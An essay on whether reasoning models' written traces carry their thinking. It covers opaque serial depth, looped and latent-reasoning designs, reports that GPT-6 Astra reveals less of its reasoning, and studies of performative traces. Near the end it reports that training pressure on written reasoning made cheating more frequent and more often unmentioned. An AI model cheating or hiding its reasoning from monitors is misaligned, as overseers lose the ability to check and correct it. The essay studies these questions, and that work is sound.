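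The three-minute figure has doubled about every 373 days since 2019 (95 per cent interval: 167 to 691 days). At the median rate, it would reach about 25 minutes by 2030. Ward and colleagues had measured human times for only some benchmarks and used Claude Opus 4.7's estimates for others, but the trend was similar when they kept only the questions with measured times. They regard the figures as a lower bound because answering immediately is unusual for a reasoning model and better prompting might raise them.

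The time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how many sequential steps it requires. Someone looking for the tallest person in a list of 200 heights reads them one after another, but a transformer can attend to many of them at once. A task that takes a person three minutes may therefore require far fewer sequential steps than that time suggests.

### Perplexity and unwritten reasoning

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and 14 co-authors studied what improves this ability in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that some changes of architecture improve it and that lower perplexity in the base model does too. The base model is the network after pretraining and before any further training. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text:

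perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p_i),

where N is the number of tokens in the text and p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that gave every actual token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as though it were always guessing among four equally likely options. Perfect prediction would give 1.

The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also collects evidence that base models with lower perplexity tend to become models that can do more without a reasoning trace.

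One plausible reason is that human writing leaves inferences out. For example, a text might read "Ann is taller than Bo, who is taller than Cy, so the tallest of the three is Ann." A model that hasn't combined the two comparisons might give each name a probability of one third, for a perplexity of 3 on the final "Ann". A model that has combined them might give "Ann" 0.9, for a perplexity of about 1.1. Because the text has no intermediate step between the comparisons and the final name, the model can improve its prediction only by doing the inference within a forward pass. But better data and larger networks could also lower perplexity and improve unwritten reasoning separately, and a correlation can't distinguish these explanations.

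If the explanation is right, pretraining gives the model a reason to use English words in their ordinary senses, which supports the view that models think in written sentences. But it also trains the model to work out what follows from those words without writing it down, which counts against that view.

### Opaque serial depth

Better pretraining can make fuller use of one forward pass, but the pass still has a fixed number of layers. To compare designs that might escape this limit, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use opaque serial depth, the measure introduced earlier. Its formal definition starts with the depth of any function f:

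Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of Length(P)).

A circuit breaks f down into elementary operations, and a path is a chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. The minimum selects the circuit whose longest path is shortest, so a needlessly sequential way of computing f doesn't add to its depth. The circuit can't be vastly larger than the network, because otherwise a giant table of every possible input and output would count as a circuit, and a long calculation could look shallow.

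Opaque serial depth measures only the serial computation between points marked as interpretable, usually the tokens. An exact value would require finding the shallowest circuit for that computation. Nobody knows how to do this for a large network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound from the network as built.

Their own small example is a network with one input number, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output number. Each hidden unit replaces a negative result with zero.

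1. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then applies the zero rule. The multiplications happen in parallel, so the layer adds 2 to the depth.
2. In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights, adds the four products two at a time, which takes two rounds, and applies the zero rule. This adds 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds the products, which adds 1 + 2 = 3.

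The total is 9. Suppose a program runs this network three times and feeds each output into the next run. No opaque stretch is longer than 9 if each output is a readable token, but one can be as long as 27 if the outputs are raw numbers that nobody can read. The arithmetic and the total length of the chain are the same in both cases, but only with readable tokens could a person check the chain at two points along the way.

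The measure describes what a design permits, and a network may leave much of its depth unused. It also depends on which points count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit there is no clean definition of that. An interpretable point shows only part of the computation at one moment, so someone who can read two consecutive tokens may still not know what happened between them.

### Two ways to go deeper without tokens

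Coconut, a method that Meta published in 2024, removes tokens from the intermediate steps. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) describes how, instead of sampling a token at the end of a forward pass, Coconut feeds the last hidden state, a vector, back in as the next input. After several of these "continuous thoughts", the model returns to ordinary tokens for its answer. A 60-layer model that goes through six such vectors before its answer can use 7 × 60 = 420 layers in sequence without writing anything in between. Each vector can also carry far more information than a token. Coconut's designers hoped that a vector could hold several possible next steps at once, where a model writing words would have to choose one.

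A looped transformer still writes tokens but does more computation before each one. It runs the same block of layers repeatedly, passing the hidden states from the end of one loop to the start of the next, so 20 layers looped six times are equivalent in depth to 120 layers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes a 2025 Google paper which found that, on many reasoning tasks, such a model comes close to an ordinary model with the same total depth and no repeated layers. It also describes an experiment in which a model with 3.5 billion parameters, looped often enough, performed about as well as one with 50 billion.

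| Design | How a result can travel without text | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Up through the layers of one pass | That of one pass |
| Looped transformer | Round the same layers again, before the next token | One loop × the number of loops |
| Recurrent network | In a state that each position hands to the next | Grows with layers plus tokens |
| Latent chain of thought, such as Coconut | In a hidden state fed back as input | One pass × the number of latent steps |
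| Memory that stores activations | In vectors that the model saves and reads later | No limit set by layers or tokens |

The table combines Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis with a closely related measure that Sheffield and colleagues set out for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. For Gemma 3 27B, a standard transformer from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of at most 11,662 at its maximum input length. If a model of that depth took 100 latent steps, the bound would rise to about 1.2 million.

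Writing tokens alongside such a computation doesn't reduce its depth. Redwood Research points out that a model could generate text in parallel with its hidden state, which would leave the long path through the hidden state intact. The trace might then be fluent, relevant and as long as ever, but none of the reasoning would have to pass through it.

### Whether hidden steps do any work

A hidden vector that replaces a reasoning token might still contribute nothing, just as a written step might. Kshirsagar tested this in chess. He trained Qwen3-14B on 12,002 positions, each with a strong move and an explanation in five sections. He then replaced the written sections with latent thoughts one at a time, and finally applied reinforcement learning in which illegal moves earned no reward. During this last stage, the share of legal moves rose from 48 to 61 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for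 a version that reasoned in words. The quality of the moves did not improve.

Next he interfered with the latent thoughts. Replacing them all with one fixed vector, or disturbing them with matched random noise, did not significantly change the share of legal moves. Removing them lowered it slightly. Only replacing them with exact zeros caused a large drop, to 1 per cent before reinforcement learning and 9 per cent after it. The fixed vector is the strongest evidence, because it contains nothing about the position on the board. Kshirsagar concludes that the latent thoughts mainly helped to shape the weights during training, and that the model does not use them as a scratchpad when it plays.

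By the standard applied to tokens in the previous section, these vectors fail as vehicles of thought, because their content doesn't matter, though their presence matters somewhat, as a row of dots can. But the result comes from one model that still played illegal moves 39 per cent of the time, and judging whether a move is legal may need few sequential steps. In an experiment by Brauer and colleagues, copying activations between rows of dots sometimes carried one question's answer over to another, which shows that the content of unwritten states can affect a model's answer.

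Latent reasoning has also been hard to improve with reinforcement learning, the usual method. Kshirsagar cites two other groups that found no significant gain from it. One of them used a Coconut-style model and attributed the result to the training method, which works by raising the probability of intermediate tokens and so can't work when the model doesn't produce any.

### What is known about Astra, and what is only reported

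OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, brought these designs to public attention. Shortly before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model but meant it would reveal less of its thinking. *OpenAI新模型“Astra”*, a Chinese account of that report by 董, calls the technique recurrent depth and says it passes a problem through the layers repeatedly before the model produces the next word. It adds that OpenAI was having the model use fewer loops so that its chain of thought would stay visible. In December, draganover still described Astra only as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

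OpenAI has said more publicly about the consequences of Astra's design than about the design itself. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that the company's chief scientist said it is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable. He also said that Astra's depth is within twice that of GPT-4, which would allow two loops through a network as deep as GPT-4 but not dozens. Redwood Research considers even a twofold increase equivalent to years of growth in the depth of ordinary models.

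OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's chain of thought is also less useful than its predecessors' for finding out what the model is doing. Redwood Research calls the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. The AI researcher and writer Sebastian Raschka disagrees in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). According to 华尔街见闻's Chinese account, *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, he argues that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and goes back over its work less, so it needs less written reasoning. He notes that in the earlier GPT-5.6 family, Luna uses 80 per cent more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody concludes that Sol hides its reasoning.

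Raschka's explanation accounts for a shorter trace without any reasoning having moved out of it. The two explanations predict different results when the model cannot write a trace, because a deeper network should then do better than expected from its perplexity. On one benchmark, Astra scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the line fitted to earlier models. On another, the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 8 above it. These gaps favour some change besides better text prediction, though changes in later training could also produce them. The figures come from draganover's post by way of Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary, so they need checking against the original.

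The same summary gives an estimate that an internal OpenAI model can do tasks that take a person 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50, without visible reasoning. Ward and colleagues projected 25 minutes for 2030. The comparison is rough because the two figures may rest on different tasks, but even 15 minutes would be five times what Ward and colleagues found for GPT-5.5.

### What a token-based language of thought loses

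Suppose a model is told that Ann is taller than Bo, Bo is 180 centimetres tall, and Cy is 5 feet 7 inches tall. A full trace would convert Cy's height to about 170 centimetres and then continue: "Ann is taller than Bo. Bo is taller than Cy. So Ann is taller than Cy." If the model instead works out the middle step in its activations, it might generate only "Ann is taller than Bo. So Ann is taller than Cy."

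The written argument is now missing a premise, "Bo is taller than Cy." On Fodor's theory a premise, unlike a rule, needs a vehicle, and here that vehicle is not a sentence in the trace. Human readers can follow the trace easily and barely notice the gap because they fill in the premise from the prompt, but it is still not among the symbols the model wrote.

The trace also stops being the only medium of reasoning. When one premise is written and the other isn't, the model has to combine them to reach the conclusion. A transformer does this in its activations, so the written premise enters the inference in the same form as the unwritten one. Written premises take that form even when the trace contains every premise, but in that case a defender of the trace as a language of thought could describe the forward pass as machinery that turns sentences into further sentences. That description leaves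 out a premise stored in the machinery itself.

The shortened trace also loses the exact recurrence of symbols. In the full trace, "Bo" ends one sentence and begins the next, and a program could check whether these are the same token or two tokens with the same spelling. In the shortened trace, the Bo who is taller than Cy exists only as part of some pattern of activation, which can match the written "Bo" only to the degree that two vectors are similar. A vector can also lie between two claims. In Smolensky's scheme, with the numbers used earlier, "Bo is taller than Cy" was (1, 1, 5, 1), and "Cy is taller than Bo" is (1, −1, 5, −1). A network could hold their average, (1, 0, 5, 0). Querying that vector for who is taller gives (0.5, 2.5), which is halfway between Bo and Cy. No English sentence expresses the same thing. "Either Bo or Cy is taller" is a definite claim, whereas the average is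 a partial commitment to each of two claims. Coconut's designers hoped for something like this, and it may well be useful for searching, but it lacks the discreteness that made tokens such good candidates for Fodor's symbols.

The unwritten step has no public meaning either. The written sentence "Bo is taller than Cy" has a meaning in English, though one still has to check that the model uses the words that way. An experimenter has to propose a content for a pattern of activation and test it. The pattern might represent that Bo is taller than Cy, that Cy is under 180 centimetres, or that Cy is the shortest of the three, all of which lead to the same next sentence. Distinguishing them takes further experiments, such as adding a fourth person who is shorter than Cy and checking which of the model's other answers change. A probe alone isn't enough, because a probe trained to detect "Bo is taller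 than Cy" will succeed on any pattern that reliably occurs with that fact.

The last thing lost is explanation, the main thing Fodor wanted from a language of thought. He explained a valid inference by the form of its sentences, and the full trace fits that explanation. The shortened trace has the form "a is taller than b, so a is taller than c", which is invalid, and a process that followed it would be wrong about many trios of people. If the model is reliable, the form of its written sentences can't be the reason. Changing Cy's height in the prompt to 6 feet 2 inches could confirm this. The first written sentence would stay the same, but a competent model should stop drawing the conclusion, because Cy would then be taller than Bo and could be taller than Ann.

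These losses don't all grow at the same rate. With even one unwritten premise, the trace is no longer the only vehicle of the reasoning. Completeness and explanation by form fail only at the unwritten steps, so a 300-line trace with ten such steps keeps most of both.

### Thinking in several media

A defender of written thought can accept all this and give up only the claim that tokens are the sole medium. A believer in Mentalese can grant that people also think in images. Even Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue for several inner languages, and in Carruthers's 2002 proposal, natural language has one job, combining the results of the mind's many systems. By analogy, a reasoning model could think partly in tokens and partly in activations.

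The analogy with Carruthers holds only in part. He proposes that separate results come together in a sentence. Within a transformer's forward pass, they come together in the activations, before the sentence is written. Between passes, tokens play a role closer to the one he proposed, because in a long chain of steps the written text makes one stage's result available to the whole of the next. Writing a token also forces a choice. A model that holds both orderings of Bo and Cy in its activations has to write one of them, and the later text builds on it.

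Growth figures suggest that this job is becoming more important. Ward and colleagues compare their doubling time of 373 days with 182 days for software tasks that models do with a trace, and they attribute most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning. Over two years, task length grows by a factor of about 4 at the first rate and about 16 at the second. The comparison somewhat overstates the trace's contribution, because a model working on software also runs programs and learns from their output. The more recent estimates for OpenAI's models, if they hold up, would also narrow the gap.

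Models also benefit from writing more often than their depth requires. A problem that takes a person five hours divides into 100 stretches of three minutes, and in principle a model like GPT-5.5 might write down one result after each. But the model succeeds at three-minute stretches only half the time, so it would almost never get all 100 right. To finish the problem half the time, without any chance to correct errors, it would have to get each stretch right about 99.3 per cent of the time. The obvious way to do that is to use shorter stretches and write down more results. With 25-minute stretches, the problem has only 12, and the required reliability falls to about 94 per cent.

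On the pluralist view, the tokens would explain the order of a model's intermediate results on a long problem, what it can still use thousands of tokens later, and why an altered 604 leads to a total that is too low by exactly 200. They would not explain how the model gets from one written result to the next. This is a smaller role than Fodor gave to Mentalese, which was supposed to cover each step of inference, but it would be hard to describe what the model does on a long problem without mentioning the sentences it writes.

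How much reasoning has to go through the tokens therefore depends on the architecture. In a standard transformer, any chain of steps too long for a single pass must use them. Looping the layers lets the model do more steps between tokens, and a Coconut-style model could do all its intermediate reasoning in vectors and write only the answer in words. If a model has a recurrent state that bypasses the text, the argument from depth no longer shows that a long trace contributed to the answer. Researchers could show that only by changing steps in the trace and seeing whether the later output changes.

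## Which sentences, if any, state what the model believes

Editing a written step can show that a model relies on it, but people often rely on sentences they don't believe. A detective who thinks the butler is innocent may still rely on "The butler did it" to work out what would follow if it were true. Anyone who treats a trace as a language of thought therefore needs a way to tell which of its sentences the model believes.

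### What puts a sentence in the belief box

Representationalists say a mental sentence is a belief if it is in the "belief box," their shorthand for the role that makes it one. The term comes from Schiffer (1981), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two parts of that role. The sentence serves as a basis for further inference, and it combines with desires to produce action. If Mary believes there is orange juice in the refrigerator and wants some, she walks to the refrigerator. If "there is orange juice in the refrigerator" were in her desire box instead, she might go shopping. Defenders of the theory leave it to psychology to discover the full role.

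A believed sentence can also have parts that the thinker doesn't believe. The detective may believe "If the butler did it, the knife is in the pantry", which has "the butler did it" as a constituent. So even a complete list of the sentences in a trace would not be a list of beliefs. Suppose a model has to solve 3x − 5 = 7 and generates this trace:

1. The equation is 3x − 5 = 7.
2. Suppose x is 3.
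3. Then 3x − 5 is 4.
4. Wait, that is wrong.
5. The left side must go up by 3, and each extra 1 in x adds 3.
6. So x is 4.

Line 3 follows from line 2, which is only a supposition, so a sentence can support inferences without being believed. Belief would show in what else the model does with "x is 3". If it believed the sentence, it should be ready to give 3 as the answer, or to reply "13" if someone interrupted to ask for x + 10. A competent model that was only supposing it would do neither. The words "x is 3" would be the same in both cases, so the difference has to come from "Suppose" and from how later forward passes respond to it.

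Line 3 doesn't state a belief as written either, because 3x − 5 is really 7. The model could instead believe that if x is 3, then 3x − 5 is 4. Line 4 doesn't reject this conditional, because line 5 relies on it. The left side must go up by 3 only if the trial value gave 4. So "That is wrong" rejects "x is 3", not the arithmetic. If the model had recalculated 9 − 5 instead, the same words would have cast doubt on line 3. Which belief line 4 states, if any, therefore depends on what the model does next.

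Line 6 is the best candidate, because the answer depends on it. But the model may have formed the belief earlier. The equation is easy, and the activations might have encoded the answer before line 2. In that case, line 2 would be like a trial value that a teacher writes down already knowing it will fail.

On Fodor's theory, someone who gives up a belief removes the sentence from their belief box. But a trace only grows, so a rejected line such as "x is 3" stays in it, and every later pass can still attend to that line. The whole trace therefore can't be the belief box. At most, the box consists of the lines that later passes still treat as true.

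### The chess program and what the weights store

The chess program in Dennett's objection, which seemed to think it should get its queen out early, raises the opposite problem of a belief without a sentence. Describing the program this way was useful because an opponent could count on chasing its queen around the board. Dennett thought the description captured something that emerged from the program's computations, and he expected talk of human beliefs to be related just as indirectly to human psychology. This fits his interpretationism, the view that belief is whatever best makes sense of behaviour.

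Fodor replies that rules can stay implicit. The theory requires an explicit representation only where consulting it is an actual step in the process, and the program never looks up a rule about the queen.

The same reply covers much of what a model has learned but never writes down. A model that always tries small whole numbers first may seem to think that solutions are usually small. If this is only a habit, like the program's habit with the queen, no line of its trace has to state it. But a model that adds 93 to Mozart's age at death without writing anything down needs the number 35 as a premise. By Fodor's principle, 35 must then have a vehicle, and the only one available is in the activations. Facts in the weights that play no part in the current problem resemble the belief that there are no elephants on Jupiter.

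However, the distinction between premises and rules is harder to make in a network. A chess program typically keeps the position in memory and the rules in its code, whereas a transformer's weights contain both the fact about Mozart and whatever makes the model add correctly. Researchers would have to find out whether a distinct state with the right content arises during the forward pass and affects the answer. They know roughly what to look for with 35, but much less about what to look for with "solutions are usually small".

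There is also an argument that nothing in the weights is a belief. Grace Helton holds that a person believes something only if they can change their mind in response to strong evidence against it, and a model's weights don't change after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do respond to evidence in the prompt. If someone shows a model records giving Mozart's age at death as 36, it can use 36 for the rest of the conversation, although the weights still favour 35. On this account, the model could have beliefs in its activations even if the facts stored in its weights only guide what it does. A fact from training would then become a belief, if at all, when the model recalls it.

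### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards that a state can meet to varying degrees. They intend the standards for internal representations, such as a direction in activation space that separates sentences the model treats as true from those it treats as false, but the same standards can also be applied to written sentences.

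**Accuracy** requires the representation to be mostly right where the model ought to know the answer, because we attribute beliefs partly to explain the model's success. Line 2 of the trace is false, so a trace can meet this standard only after someone sets aside its suppositions and withdrawn claims. Accuracy is also weak evidence by itself. Other researchers had trained probes that seemed to detect truth with over 80 per cent accuracy, but this fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences containing "not". The probes had found some other property that went with truth in the original sentences. Written sentences could be accurate for a similar reason, since a model that repeats what most people write will often be right.

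**Coherence** requires that the sentences be consistent, that sentences with the same meaning get the same verdict, and that combinations such as "A and B" get a verdict whenever A and B each have one. If we count every line of the trace, it implies both that x is 3 and that x is 4. It becomes consistent if we count only the lines still in force at a given moment. But consistency isn't enough to identify beliefs, because suppositions can be consistent too. A proof by contradiction, for example, may proceed logically for pages from an assumption that its author rejects.

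**Uniformity** requires one method of reading the representation to work on every subject. Written sentences do well on this criterion because the same English grammar lets a reader interpret "So x is 4" and "So the capital is Canberra". Activations do worse. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction representing truth seemed to differ between positively and negatively worded statements about cities. The advantage of written sentences may be superficial, though, because similar sentences would play different roles if a model relied on its written conclusions in arithmetic but ignored them in questions of recall.

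**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If an experimenter pushes the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should switch to the newspaper. Altering the written 404 is a similar test, and it lowered the next total by exactly 200. But altering a supposition would change the next line too, so a test for belief also has to look at the answer and at other things the model does. Those effects are hard to predict without knowing the model's goals, since a model trying to deceive needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does.

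The standards mostly concern a single moment, but a belief should also guide behaviour consistently over time. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, because a slight change in a prompt's wording can change what a model does. One response is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varying outputs, and that the model doesn't always say what it believes.

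Only the first response helps someone looking for beliefs in the trace. If a model solves a hard equation twice and concludes in one run that x is 4 and in the other that x is 5, each conclusion might be a belief that lasts as long as its text. The other response places the belief in something underlying the text. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive. Agents that write and test software behave as if they had plans, but users set their goals, and each session usually starts without memory of earlier ones.

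### Asserting a sentence and reading it aloud

A simpler approach is to treat a model's sentences as assertions. A person who sincerely asserts something represents themselves as believing it. This is why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, as G. E. Moore noticed in 1942, even though both halves could be true. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading the words aloud.

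Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 language models recognise the connection between asserting something and believing it. They wrote 200 sentences in which a speaker called Robin asserts something and adds that she doesn't believe it, and asked the models whether what she said made sense. Nearly all the models ranked these sentences as people do, below ordinary sentences and above outright contradictions. In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment, and she adds that she doesn't believe it. With reasoning switched on, the models accepted the sentence 53 percentage points more often when Robin read it than when she asserted it. For an ordinary sentence, the increase was only 6 points.

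The models seem to have reached these judgements by applying a remembered rule, not by thinking about what Robin believed. Their traces suggest this, and the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of theirs. When Zheng and colleagues asked what Robin would say if her evidence showed that something was true but she believed it was false, the models answered that she would deny it. When asked separately which speakers might produce Moore's sentence, they included Robin in that same state, although by their own account she would have said something else. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

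This experiment is about Robin's beliefs, so it doesn't show that the models don't believe what they write, but it removes one reason to assume they do. A model can learn that assertion goes with belief without its own sentences following that rule, and "So x is 4" could be more like a line from a worksheet than a statement of what the model believes.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

If the model already has the answer while it generates "Suppose x is 3", the activations might show it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for such cases in DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They call a trace performative if the model is already confident of its answer but keeps generating text that doesn't reveal this. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, each with four options. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly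 requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. At successive points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe read the activations for all the tokens generated up to that point.
- Forced answering cut the trace off and made the model choose an option at once.
- A reader, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw only the question and the text so far. It named the option the trace had settled on, or gave no answer if the trace had not settled on one.

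The probe computes z = W_v H · softmax(W_q H), where H has one column of activations per token. W_q gives each token a score, softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and W_v converts the weighted average of the columns into z, which holds a score for each of the four options. Simpler probes that used one token at a time did little better than chance, probably because no single token reliably encodes the answer.

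On the easy questions, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the beginning of the trace, long before the reader could. On the hard questions, all three began with low accuracy and improved gradually. To measure the contrast, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace. The table shows the average difference between the reader's rate and the rates of the other two methods. A difference near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the answer became available inside the model.

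| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answering against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easy | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, easy | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, hard | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On hard questions, the gap almost vanished for DeepSeek-R1, but for GPT-OSS-120B it was still about half as large as on the easy ones. Which questions are easy also depends on the model. In a version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance even on the easy questions, and its accuracy rose sharply only in the second half of the trace.

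On one easy question about a historical term, the probe was over 90 per cent confident of option B before R1 had written anything. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Much of this text seems unnecessary. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95 per cent confidence, they saved 80 per cent of the tokens on the easy questions and kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy.

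Boppana and colleagues also examined steps in which the model reconsiders, backtracks or has a sudden realisation, as in "Wait, that is wrong". In 215 of R1's 522 traces on the easy questions, the probe's confidence never fell below 90 per cent. Steps of this kind made up 2.0 per cent of those traces and 4.5 per cent of the others. The researchers infer that these steps are genuine when they appear. The figures support only the weaker claim that they are more common when the model is uncertain, because they also occurred at nearly half the rate in traces where the probe stayed confident.

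If a "wait" reports a change of mind, it should also come at about the time of the change. Boppana and colleagues checked whether such steps occurred within ten steps of a large shift in the probe's confidence. For R1 on the easy questions, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift. For GPT-OSS-120B, they tended to come before one. The pattern changed with the set of questions and the size of the window, so it is not true in general that a "wait" reports a change or that it causes one.

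In one case the text and the probe did change together. The question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that is correct in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 per cent. At step 38 the trace turned to the difference between the two versions, and both the probe and the text moved to the correct answer. High probe confidence partway through a trace therefore doesn't show that the rest of the trace has no effect on the answer.

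The probe may not detect a belief either. It shows that the activations contain information about the eventual answer, but not that the model uses this information, as Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires. Forced answering comes closer to the belief box, since the model has to act, and it chooses B. But it may reach a decision only because it has to. The two methods make up for some of each other's weaknesses, and their agreement on the easy questions is good evidence that the model was at least disposed to answer B from the start.

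Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found a similar pattern in nine models on seven sets of problems. They used the logit lens to read off the probability of the correct answer after each step, counted the model as committed once this exceeded 0.3, and checked whether the text had already stated the answer. The two measures agreed on 61.9 per cent of steps on average. In the most common kind of mismatch, 58.0 per cent of those detected, the text continued but the probability barely changed. Replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

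The measure is rough because it can't detect commitment to a wrong answer and counts the answer as stated once the right string appears anywhere. In the trace about 3x − 5 = 7, it would count the "4" in line 3, where 4 is the value of the left side. Li and colleagues also found that agreement tended to be lower where the trace improved accuracy more, which complicates the idea that traces are more faithful where they are more necessary. A trace can evidently help a model reach an answer and still be a poor record of when the model reached it.

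Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small run that put direct training pressure on a model's written reasoning. According to the report, the frequency of words about cheating fell by 61 per cent during the run, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent and the share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

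### When the trace and the activations disagree

In the history question, R1 generated text about needing to recall a term while its activations already pointed to B. We can describe what it believed at that point in four ways, each with a drawback.

If the trace states the belief, R1 had no view about the answer until the text reached one. Beliefs are then easy to find and have public meanings, but they are less connected to action, because a model that would choose B whenever someone stopped it doesn't believe that B is right until it writes that down. The cases of override are worse, because the written steps lead to 447 and the model answers 647. If the model believed the written total, that belief had no influence on its answer.

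Placing the belief in the activations restores that influence and fits the easy questions best, but it makes the belief much harder to identify. A probe trained to predict a letter doesn't show whether the state means that B is the correct term, that B looks like the usual answer to such questions, or only that "B" is the next letter to write. A later sentence may also change a belief found this way, as it did in the Python question, so the text still helps form beliefs even if it doesn't contain them.

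The system might instead have one belief in the text and another in the activations. People can be divided in this way. Zheng and colleagues describe someone who has seen the inspection results for a glass skywalk and accepts that it is safe, but still steps back because they expect the glass to give way. However, Herrmann and Levinstein value coherence partly because it lets us understand a model as seeing the world in roughly one way, and we can't understand a divided model like that. Attributing two beliefs also explains nothing unless it predicts which belief will control which behaviour. Perhaps the text controls long calculations and the activations control quick answers, but someone would have to test that on new cases.

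Finally, there may be no fact of the matter about what the model believes. Goldstein and Levinstein mention, without assessing it, the possibility that language models differ so much from familiar minds that our concepts don't determinately apply to them. Someone could accept this only for cases of conflict and still say that a model believes x is 4 when its text, activations and answer all agree. For the history question, the most accurate description would then be that the activations pointed to B and the text did not yet contain an answer. This description leaves out little about the mechanism, but it rules out some criticisms of the model. A lie requires a belief that contradicts what one says, so if R1 had no determinate belief about B, its remark about needing to recall the term was not a lie.
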